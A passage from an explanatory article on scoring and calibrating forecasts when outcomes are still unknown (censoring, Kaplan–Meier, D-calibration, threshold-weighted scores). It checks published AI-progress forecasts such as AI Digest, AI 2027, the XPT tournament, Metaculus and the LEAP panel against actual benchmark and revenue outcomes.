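Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014), in *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, warn against both shortcuts. They wanted to predict heart attacks and strokes over five years from a US health system's records. But 71% of the patients had not been followed long enough to show whether they had had one, so either shortcut would have distorted most of the data.

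The wording of a question determines which answer can be known early. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knew that the question had been resolved by 2025 could deduce that the answer was "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set used to test language models, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced in this way.

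Their remedy is to use only questions for which the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the evaluation date. In the invented example, that means waiting the full two years and then scoring all 100 questions. This requires no assumption about missing answers, but if an organiser asks many questions on the same day, the ones that have reached their deadlines will be those with short horizons. The US economic forecasters were overconfident more than a year ahead but not near the outcome date, so good calibration at short horizons may not carry over to long ones.

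An evaluator does not need to wait if the forecaster also gave probabilities for earlier dates. If the forecaster gave each event a 15% chance of happening in the first year, the evaluator can check those forecasts against the 15 events at the end of that year.

Counting each forecast only up to the moment its question closed also fails, because it makes a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too low. After two years, 30 of the 100 events have happened, on average halfway through the period, so each of those forecasts would count for about 15%. The other 70 would count for 30% each. The total is 25.5 expected events, compared with 30 observed. *How to evaluate the calibration of a disease risk prediction tool* (Viallon, Bénichou and colleagues, 2007) identifies this error in published medical studies.

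### Estimating the rate from incomplete records

Forecasts often start at different times, and the outcomes of older ones can help estimate the missing outcomes of newer ones. Suppose an organiser asked 50 questions two years before the evaluation date and another 50 one year before it. Each question was about whether an event would happen within two years of the question being asked. In the first year after the questions were asked, 10 events happened in each batch. In the second year, 10 more happened in the older batch. The newer batch has not had a second year yet.

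| Method | Calculation | Estimated two-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use only questions with known answers | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Count open questions as "no" | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 | 40% |

The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* divides the period into steps and uses every question that was still open and under observation at each step. In the first year, 80 of 100 events did not happen. Of the 40 older questions still open after that, 30 got through the second year without the event. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.75 gives a 60% chance that an event does not happen within two years. (The full method takes a new step at every date on which an event happens.)

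The calculation assumes that questions that drop out of observation have the same prospects as questions of the same age that remain. Here, it assumes that achievements in the newer batch will happen at the same rate in their second year as those in the older batch did. The estimate will be too low if the field is now progressing faster, and too high if the organiser has started asking about harder achievements.

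Cases lost for other reasons need the same assumption, which may be less plausible for them. If maintainers tend to close a leaderboard when a benchmark is about to be solved, the lost cases are those where the event was closest, and the estimate will again be too low. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) notes that Kaplan–Meier estimates can stay biased under such conditions however much data there is.

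Viallon and colleagues measured how much the choice of method matters. They simulated a perfectly calibrated tool for predicting disease over ten years and applied it to 20,000 people at a time. The ratio of expected to observed cases should have been 1. When the true risk was 10%, they found:

| People whose ten-year status was unknown | Ratio using known cases only | Ratio using Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|
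| 5% | 0.976 | 1.001 |
| 10% | 0.950 | 1.001 |
| 20% | 0.893 | 1.001 |

In the last row, the 95% confidence interval contained the correct ratio in only 0.3% of 1,000 simulations when it was based on known cases, and in 95% with Kaplan–Meier.

They then tested a real breast cancer tool on French women. In one group of 82,402, the ten-year status of just over half was unknown. When they counted only the women whose status was known, cancer was 2.4 times as common as the tool had predicted. With Kaplan–Meier it was 1.7 times as common, so the tool did underestimate the risk, but by much less than it appeared to with the simpler method.

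If forecasters state whole distributions, an evaluator can make this comparison at every date. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes a check that averages all the forecast curves and compares the result with the Kaplan–Meier curve. Because it compares averages, it will miss errors that cancel out, such as when half the forecasts are too early and half are too late.

### Weighting the outcomes that are known

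Kaplan–Meier gives a rate for a whole group, but the Brier score needs an outcome for each question. *Inverse-probability weighting* gives known outcomes extra weight to make up for similar outcomes that are missing. If half the questions are still under observation at a certain age, each outcome observed at that age counts twice.

In the example with two batches, the evaluator could observe all 100 questions throughout their first year, so the 20 events from that year have a weight of 1. The evaluator could observe only half the questions through a second year, so the 10 events from that year and the 30 questions that ended without an event have a weight of 2. The 40 newer questions that are still open have a weight of 0. The weighted totals are 20 + 20 = 40 for "yes" and 60 for "no", so the share of "yes" outcomes is 40%, as before. If every forecast was 40%, the weighted Brier score is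 0.24, which is what a calibrated forecaster should expect.

The method needs two assumptions. The first is that, among cases that look alike to the evaluator, whether an outcome goes missing is unrelated to when the event happens. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed for the whole period.

Kvamme and Borgan (2019) point out in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* that knowing more about the cases can break the second assumption. An evaluator who calculates each question's weight from its date will find that the older questions were certain to be observed for two years and the newer ones had no chance of it. Every known outcome then gets a weight of 1, and the estimate returns to 30 of 60, or 50%. A flexible statistical model can cause the same problem without the evaluator noticing if other details of the questions reveal when they were asked.

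Kvamme and Borgan found the problem in data from a music-streaming service. They compared two methods of predicting when customers would cancel. One properly accounted for customers who had not yet cancelled, while the other discarded them and so predicted too many cancellations. With the usual weights, the biased method scored better at long durations. More detailed weights mostly reversed this, but the biased method still scored better at the longest durations.

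They propose a score that drops each case after the date its observation was due to end, whether or not the event has happened. In the example, the two-year score would use only the 50 older questions, of which 20, or 40%, were "yes". It leaves out the 10 "yes" answers already known from the newer batch because that batch's "no" answers are not in yet. The one-year score can still use all 100 questions. This method applies the remedy of Paleka and colleagues separately at each date. It requires knowing when observation of each case would have ended, so it works when observation ends at a planned evaluation date but not when cases are lost unexpectedly.

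No weighting can recover what happens after an evaluation date that all the forecasts share. If experts all made their forecasts in 2022 and the evaluator checks them in 2026, the fifth year has not been observed for any forecast. There are no observed cases to give extra weight to, and the weighting formula would divide by zero. For this reason, *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (Mao, 2026) limits predictions to a period that some patients could be followed through to the end.

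Mao also shows that an evaluator can sometimes tell whether an interval contains the outcome before knowing the outcome. One example is a prediction that a patient will spend between 140 and 340 days of the next year alive and out of hospital. By day 170, the patient has spent at least 140 days out of hospital and at least 25 in hospital, so the total must fall inside the interval. Similarly, if an event is predicted to happen between 2027 and 2035 and hasn't happened by the end of 2035, the interval doesn't contain the event's date, even though that date is still unknown.

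Hits and misses therefore become known at different times. An event in 2026 would immediately count as a miss, hits are possible only from 2027, and misses because the event came too late appear only after 2035. Simply counting the intervals settled so far can make coverage look too low at first and too high later. Mao corrects for this by weighting each settled interval by the inverse of the probability that it would still be under observation when it settled.

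### D-calibration

If an event has not happened by the evaluation date, its position in the forecast distribution (its PIT value) is unknown but has a known lower limit. For example, if a forecast gave a 30% chance that the event would happen by then and it did not, its PIT value must be above 0.3. If the forecast is correct, the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.

Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, use this idea in a test called *D-calibration*. An event that has happened adds 1 to the bin containing its PIT value, and one that has not is spread over the bins that are still possible. With five equal bins, the case above adds:

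- nothing to the bin from 0 to 0.2;
- 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, to the bin from 0.2 to 0.4, because only half of it is still possible;
- 0.2/0.7, or 2/7, to each of the three higher bins.

These add up to 1. A chi-squared test then checks whether the bins are about equally full. Haider and colleagues use ten bins and regard forecasts as calibrated if the p-value is above 0.05.

If a calibration test left out events that have not happened yet, even perfect forecasts would fail it, because the remaining events happened early and have low PIT values. Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *X-CAL* that spreading the censored cases over the PIT values they could still have removes this bias, if the time when observation ends is unrelated to the time of the event, given the information used to make the forecast.

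But the method fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that the forecasts are correct, which is what it is meant to test. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) warns that the results can be too optimistic when censored cases far outnumber uncensored ones.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 20% chance of happening by the evaluation date, and only 10 happen. If the forecasts were calibrated, 10 or fewer would happen only 0.6% of the time, so the forecasts were almost certainly too high. With five bins, D-calibration puts the 10 events that happened in the lowest bin and spreads the 90 that have not happened evenly across the other four, 22.5 in each. The chi-squared statistic is 6.25, with a p-value of 0.18, so the forecasts pass the test.

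The forecasts pass the test because it assumes four degrees of freedom. The upper four bins are equal by construction, so the data can change only the split between the lowest bin and the others, which leaves one degree of freedom. With that correction, the same statistic gives a p-value of 0.012. Even this result concerns only the first fifth of the distribution, because the upper bins would look the same however wrong the forecasts were about everything after the evaluation date.

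A low p-value doesn't measure how bad the forecasts are, either. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate such models, stresses that D-calibration is not a proper scoring rule, so it should not be used to rank forecasters.

An alternative, the Kaplan–Meier method, does not fill in the missing part. The evaluator treats the PIT value as time and plots the estimated share of events that have happened by each value. For calibrated forecasts, the curve should follow the diagonal. In the example with 10 events, it reaches 10% at a PIT value of 0.2, where it should have reached 20%, and then stops. The curve shows the fault, and it also shows that the data can test only the first 20% of the distribution.

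This again assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as those still under observation. The later part of the curve is also unreliable, because few cases are left to estimate it. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024) found that in several real datasets the curve ended while most cases still had no event.

Avati and colleagues prefer another check, which removes censored cases from comparisons at later points in the distribution but, as they describe it, keeps events that have already happened. This brings back the bias from scoring only resolved questions. In the example, every comparison above 0.2 would include the 10 events and none of the other 90 cases, so the observed frequency would be 100%.

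### Scoring forecasts up to the evaluation date

When all forecasts have the same evaluation date, the evaluator can score only what the forecasts implied up to that date, without filling in unknown outcomes. Taggart and colleagues develop this approach and test it on the 10,000 simulated product failures described earlier. The simulation includes both the pessimist, who expected the last stage of a product's life to be half as long as it was, and an optimist, who expected it to be three times as long.

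After four months, only about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those failures ranked the pessimist above the calibrated forecaster, who had the same information, because forecasts of early failure score well on products that fail early.

The score that Taggart and colleagues recommend is the *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score*. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, and let y(s) be 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. For an evaluation at time τ:

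score = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − y(s))² ds

This adds up the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?" over every moment until the evaluation date. The evaluator knows the answer at each of those moments, so the score doesn't depend on assumptions about later events. The score is proper for the period up to τ, and lower values are better.

| Forecaster | Only failures in the first 4 months | All products, up to 6 months | All products, up to 12 months |
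|---|---|---|---|
| Knew no stages | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Knew the first stage | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Knew the first two stages | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Pessimist | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Optimist | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

With the threshold-weighted score, the calibrated forecaster with the most information comes first at both dates. At 6 months the optimist beats the forecaster who knew only the first stage, but at 12 months the optimist is slightly behind. Early and later evaluations can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently without either ranking being wrong.

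The score is easy to calculate by hand for an event that has not happened. Suppose a slow forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a fast forecaster thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five. After four years it has not arrived, so y(s) is 0 for the whole four years.

- The slow forecaster's F(s) is s/10, and the score is ∫₀⁴ (s/10)² ds = 64/300, or 0.21 years.
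- The fast forecaster's F(s) is s/5, and the score is ∫₀⁴ (s/5)² ds = 64/75, or 0.85 years.

The slow forecaster is ahead. If the technology had arrived after exactly two years, the scores would have been 1.01 and 0.45, and the fast forecaster would have been ahead. One event is weak evidence about either of them. A third forecaster who agreed with the slow one about the first four years, but thought the technology would never arrive if it hadn't by then, would also score 0.21, so the data can't yet distinguish the two.

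The third forecast is legitimate. The score depends only on F(s) up to the evaluation date, so forecasters may assign some probability to the event never happening.

Stopping the calculation at the evaluation date only for events that have not happened by then does not produce a proper score. Taggart and colleagues show this for a score that Avati and colleagues had proposed and described as proper. At an evaluation after two months, the pessimist scored better than the calibrated forecaster with the same information. The score penalises probability placed after the evaluation date if the event happens before that date, but not if the event has yet to happen. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by claiming that the event is certain to happen by just after the evaluation date, whatever they believe.

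### Medians can be scored, but means cannot

Many experts give a single date instead of a distribution. If that date is a median or any other quantile, an evaluator can still score it. The evaluator replaces any forecast or outcome later than the evaluation date with the evaluation date, then applies the usual quantile score, which for a median is half the absolute error.

The slow forecaster's median is five years and the fast forecaster's is two and a half. After four years without the event, the slow forecaster's median and the outcome are both counted as four years, so the slow forecaster scores 0. The fast forecaster scores 0.75, half the 1.5-year gap between their median and four years. A median of 50 years would also have scored 0, so the slow forecaster gets no credit for being closer to the still unknown date.

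This works because a forecast's probabilities up to the evaluation date are enough to determine whether its median falls before that date and, if so, when. The same is true of the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are the ends of a 90% interval, so intervals can be scored too.

Late quantiles, however, may take a very long time to become informative. In the simulation, Taggart and colleagues compared the 90% quantiles of the forecaster who knew no stages and the one who knew the first stage, using a six-month evaluation date. Both quantiles were beyond six months for about 97% of products, so the scores were usually identical. The difference was not statistically significant with 10,000 products, and it took 500,000 to show that the better-informed forecaster scored better.

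Evaluators cannot score a mean date in this way, because the mean depends on how late the late events are. Suppose one forecast gives a 90% chance that an event will happen after one year and a 10% chance that it will happen after five. Another is the same except that it replaces five years with 25. Their means are 1.4 and 3.4 years. Whichever forecast is right, an evaluator who checks after four years will see that the event happened after one year in 90% of cases and has not happened in the rest. No score based on those observations could favour a mean of 1.4 when the first forecast is right and 3.4 when the second is. Taggart and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a survey publishes only the average of experts' expected dates, evaluators therefore cannot properly score it until the events have happened.

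These scores rank forecasters, but checking whether their dates are calibrated requires a separate test. Taggart and colleagues draw reliability diagrams for quantiles, again replacing late dates with the evaluation date. They tried this on forecasts of when the wind in Botany Bay, Sydney, would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. From the 2023 forecasts, they learned a correction that turned each single forecast time into an interval meant to contain the outcome in half of cases. On the 2024 data, the correction reduced the average interval score from 6.02 to 2.66 hours, and the corrected quantiles were close to the diagonal. The correction was possible because the wind had exceeded 15 knots in 73% of the 2023 periods. Learning a correction for rarer events would take much more data.

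### Dates known only within an interval

Sometimes an event has happened, but the evaluator knows its date only to within an interval. Suppose a forecast gave a 30% chance that a device would be in use by the 2024 survey and a 50% chance by the 2025 survey. If the device appeared between the two surveys, the PIT value lies between 0.3 and 0.5. With five bins, an evaluator following the reasoning behind D-calibration would put half the case in the second bin and half in the third. This split again assumes that the forecast is correct. The assumption distorts the test little if the surveys are frequent, because each case is then spread over a narrow range of PIT values.

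A safer method is to average the Brier scores at the survey dates, when the evaluator knows whether the event has happened. This assumes only that the event does not affect when the surveys take place. If a news report of the device prompts an extra survey, the organisers should leave that survey out.

Avati and colleagues instead score all dates except those in the gap where the event happened. Applied to regular surveys, this would reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the event has a 10% chance of happening before the first survey, 80% between the two surveys and 10% after the second. For dates between the surveys, the score would leave out the 80% of cases in which the event happened in that gap. In half of the remaining cases the event happened before the first survey, and in the other half it happened after the second. The best-scoring forecast that the event has already happened would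 therefore be 50% throughout the gap, although the true probability rises from 10% to 90%.

### Bounds when nobody knows why answers are missing

Cancelled or disputed questions may have no time pattern to exploit. The usual practice is to drop them and score the rest, which assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the known ones. That assumption may be wrong. For example, if organisers cancel questions about a product when its maker goes out of business, most of the missing answers would probably have been "no".

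Some questions that seem unanswerable do have an answer. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a company closes early in 2025, so the correct answer to a question about its third-quarter revenue is zero. Organisers should check for such answers before they cancel a question.

For the questions that remain, an evaluator can calculate the result under the two most extreme possibilities. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have answers, 24 of them "yes". If the 40 missing answers are all "no", the "yes" rate for the full set is 24%. If they are all "yes", it is 64%. The true rate must lie between these *bounds*, whatever the reason the answers are missing. Dropping the 40 questions gives a single figure, 40%, but it is correct only if the missing answers have the same "yes" rate as the others.

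The distance between the bounds equals the share of missing answers, so asking more questions narrows it only if a larger share gets answered. An evaluator with good reason to believe that between 20% and 60% of the missing answers would have been "yes" could narrow the range to 32–48%. Readers can then judge that assumption.

The bounds limit how many of these 100 events happened, but that number also depends on chance, so a calibration test has to allow for it. If the forecaster gave every event a 20% chance, the forecasts were below the lower bound of 24%. This is not evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster would see 24 or more of 100 independent events happen about 19% of the time. If every forecast was 80%, the forecasts were too high whatever the missing answers are, because at most 64 events happened, and the chance of a calibrated forecaster seeing so few is less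 than 1 in 1,000.

Bounds can also settle some comparisons between forecasters. Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who always says 90% does better only if more than 70% of the answers are "yes", which the bounds rule out. But someone who always says 20% does better if fewer than 35% are "yes", which the bounds neither confirm nor rule out.

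## AI forecasts that can already be checked

Several groups have published forecasts of AI progress for dates that have now passed or thresholds that AI has already crossed. An evaluator can use a median forecast to measure how far the consensus missed and in which direction. Testing calibration requires probabilities or intervals, which fewer of these forecasts include.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

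The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The table shows results from Epoch AI's analysis. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score while the survey was open, the earlier best score is in brackets.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 (0.60) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
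| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% (55.0%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% (2.0%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

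The benchmark forecasts were good, with the exception of SWE-bench Verified. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the consensus forecast had a root mean square error of about 12 points, compared with 35 for a forecast of no change from the higher starting values. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was only slightly better than a no-change forecast, missing by 7.1 points rather than 9.2.

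The outcomes are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the consensus error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and some leading models were never tested on it.

The three companies' combined revenue was nearly double the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting value used an outdated figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's starting value, but it grew about 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's estimate. The outdated starting value and the underestimate of growth each made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4.

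Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Three independent events with those probabilities would all happen about 12% of the time, so this is little evidence of miscalibration. A fourth question, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

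Five of the seven numerical forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. If each were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five would be too low 23% of the time. The survey therefore does not show that respondents generally underestimate progress. The published medians also cannot show whether respondents' own ranges were wide enough.

Its respondents were not typical experts. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. That half tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

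### The AI 2027 scenario

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted even faster progress, with AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's early predictions with events. They gave each quantity a pace, where 100% means it moved as fast as predicted. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and, with more data, at about 75% by July. At 75%, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months would take 16.

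The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. If each prediction is weighted equally, the mean pace in February was already 75% and the median 84%.

Progress on a single measure can be ahead of or behind a forecast, depending on which version of the forecast is used. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an *80% time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. This horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

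The scenario and the AI Digest survey came from forecasters with different methods and outlooks, but both overestimated the top SWE-bench Verified score and underestimated AI revenue. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. The revenue gap has since widened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the $38 billion that the scenario predicted for the largest AI company in September 2026 with about $65 billion at Anthropic.

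A pace below 100% is not by itself evidence that the authors were too optimistic. Todd notes that the scenario shows the course of events they thought most likely, not their median forecast, and that their most likely dates come earlier. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, events should happen after the most likely date more often than not. The scenario also gives no intervals whose coverage could be tested.

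### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament did ask for probabilities. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests about world events, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to four AI results:

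| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Institute describes these as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes", but does not specify whether that means scoring at least as high as AI did or scoring within a particular range. If it means a range, 9.3% for the MATH score could be unremarkable, since someone who spreads their probability evenly over ten ranges gives each one 10%. If it means scoring at least as high, the actual score was far into the upper tail of the forecast. The Olympiad question asked for a year, so 2.3% could be the probability of gold by 2025 or in 2025.

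If the figures are probabilities of a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, the average would be 9.7% or lower only about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time. But these four questions weren't fully independent, because the same advances in language models helped with all of them. If the results had moved together completely, the four questions would count as one test, and those chances would rise to about 10% and 25%. If the figures are instead probabilities of single ranges, testing them requires knowing how wide the ranges were.

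The evidence of bias does not depend on this, because the Institute also reports that models scored much higher than participants expected on all three benchmarks. But the participants did not underestimate technology in general, since they were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon removal. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

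The two groups were almost equally accurate overall on the resolved questions, even though the experts had given higher probabilities to all four AI results. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

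That comparison covers all the resolved questions. Simple rules do well on many of them because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted AI progress better. In July 2022, the model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%, and extending the trend in earlier scores would probably not have predicted that jump.

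*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. Because little new agreement appeared, the tournament can't show agreement outpacing accuracy. The early results also can't be used to decide whose long-term views to trust, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

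### Whole distributions for benchmark scores

The clearest case of forecast intervals that were too narrow comes from an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. In August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind began giving probability distributions for the best scores on MATH and MMLU on 30 June of each of the next four years.

By June 2022 the best MATH score was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%. Both that score and the best MMLU score were in the far upper tail of the forecasts (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). A year later the MATH score fell within Hypermind's range, but the MMLU score was far above it. Four calibrated and independent 90% intervals would produce three or more misses about 0.4% of the time. These misses are not fully independent, but their size makes chance an unlikely explanation.

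Hypermind's software may partly explain the misses. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), a participant said that Hypermind sometimes limited how wide a distribution could be. The participant thought a wider distribution might have contained the first MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile.

Steinhardt also published personal forecasts in July 2022. The following June, the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Steinhardt and the community on the Metaculus website as the best calibrated forecasters in the experiment. Their forecasts were closer than Hypermind's, but two outcomes are far too few to establish calibration. Both results would also have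 fallen near the middle if the forecast distributions had been much too wide.

Metaculus forecasters also sometimes overestimated progress. For *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, their median forecast for 2023 was 76.3%, with quartiles of 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below the lower quartile. Calibrated forecasters should see a result below their lower quartile about a quarter of the time.

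Forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament also gave distributions for MATH scores in 2024. In the first round, before Minerva's result was widely known, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was a score of 55%, which models had passed by June 2023. The experts' final forecast had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. A similar Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. If the tournament counted the same score, the result was just below the experts' 95th percentile. The experts' forecasts for 2024 were also narrower than the superforecasters', measured from the median to the 95th percentile. Steinhardt nevertheless judged the experts' forecasts better, because the results seemed less likely to exceed their 95th percentiles. Metaculus forecasts from 2023 put the chance of exceeding the experts'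 95th percentile at about 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU, compared with 25% and 50% for the superforecasters'.

### Sixty-nine questions on Metaculus

A larger test comes from 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of where the outcomes fell in the community's final forecast distributions (their PIT values). It reversed the scale for quantities where a lower number means faster progress.

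Across all questions, the outcomes were spread about as evenly as expected for calibrated forecasts, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject calibration. With 69 independent questions, the test rejects calibration only if the cumulative share of outcomes differs from the expected share by at least about 16 percentage points, so it could have missed moderate miscalibration.

Separating the questions by subject revealed faults that had cancelled out, as they did in the earlier simulation with three students. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but not significantly so. The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant.

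The distributions also seem to have been too narrow below the median. When progress was slower than the median forecast, the outcome was more often below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. With calibrated forecasts, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median should be below the 10th percentile.

It is unclear how much the non-benchmark questions reveal about AI. One measured the power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly ran scientific simulations. Others counted new papers over about six months, and those counts can depend on when conference deadlines fall. The underestimate of benchmark progress is easier to interpret, and it agrees with the tournament and Hypermind results.

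These forecasts were not noticeably worse over longer horizons, as their scores were unrelated to the time between a question's closing and its resolution. The score is higher when a forecast gave more probability density to the actual outcome. The community performed worse on these questions than on the website's average numerical question, even though this tournament offered prize money.

### The LEAP panel

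*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that should eventually allow much better tests. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys, which began in June 2025. For many quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so once enough forecast dates have passed, an evaluator can check how often the outcomes fall within their 50% intervals.

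AI has already overtaken several of the panel's central forecasts:

| Quantity and date | Central forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
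| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast comes from Murphy and colleagues. The other forecasts and outcomes come from Todd, except those for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, checked the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast itself soon after the survey closed in December 2025. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, which the median expert had expected for 2030. But the error amounts to only about three problems, because the test had 15, according to a reader's comment on the Institute's post. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and the forecast of 14% means about two. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

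Every forecast in the table was too low, but only the forecast of AI-assisted work had reached its date. The others could be shown wrong early only because they were too low, since an overestimate cannot be shown wrong until its date passes. The panel clearly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, but the table is not a fair sample of all its forecasts.

Many forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment and economic growth. Forecasters on the older Metaculus questions similarly underestimated benchmark results more than wider measures of AI's progress.

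Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, expected faster progress than most members but still forecast only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Todd gives two reasons for such misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%.

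Todd is the only panel member who has published a count of how many outcomes fell inside the forecast intervals. Three did and two did not, both because progress was faster than forecast. If these were the panel's standard intervals, which run from the 25% point to the 75% point, a calibrated forecaster should expect two or three hits out of five, so on this evidence Todd's intervals were not too narrow. If they were 90% intervals, the count would look worse, because a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits only 8% of the time. The count is also provisional, because two of the hits are forecasts for the end of 2026. One is a range of about five to nine hours for the time horizon, and the other is a revenue forecast with a median of $225 billion, which Todd concedes may prove too high.

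### Disagreement compared with error

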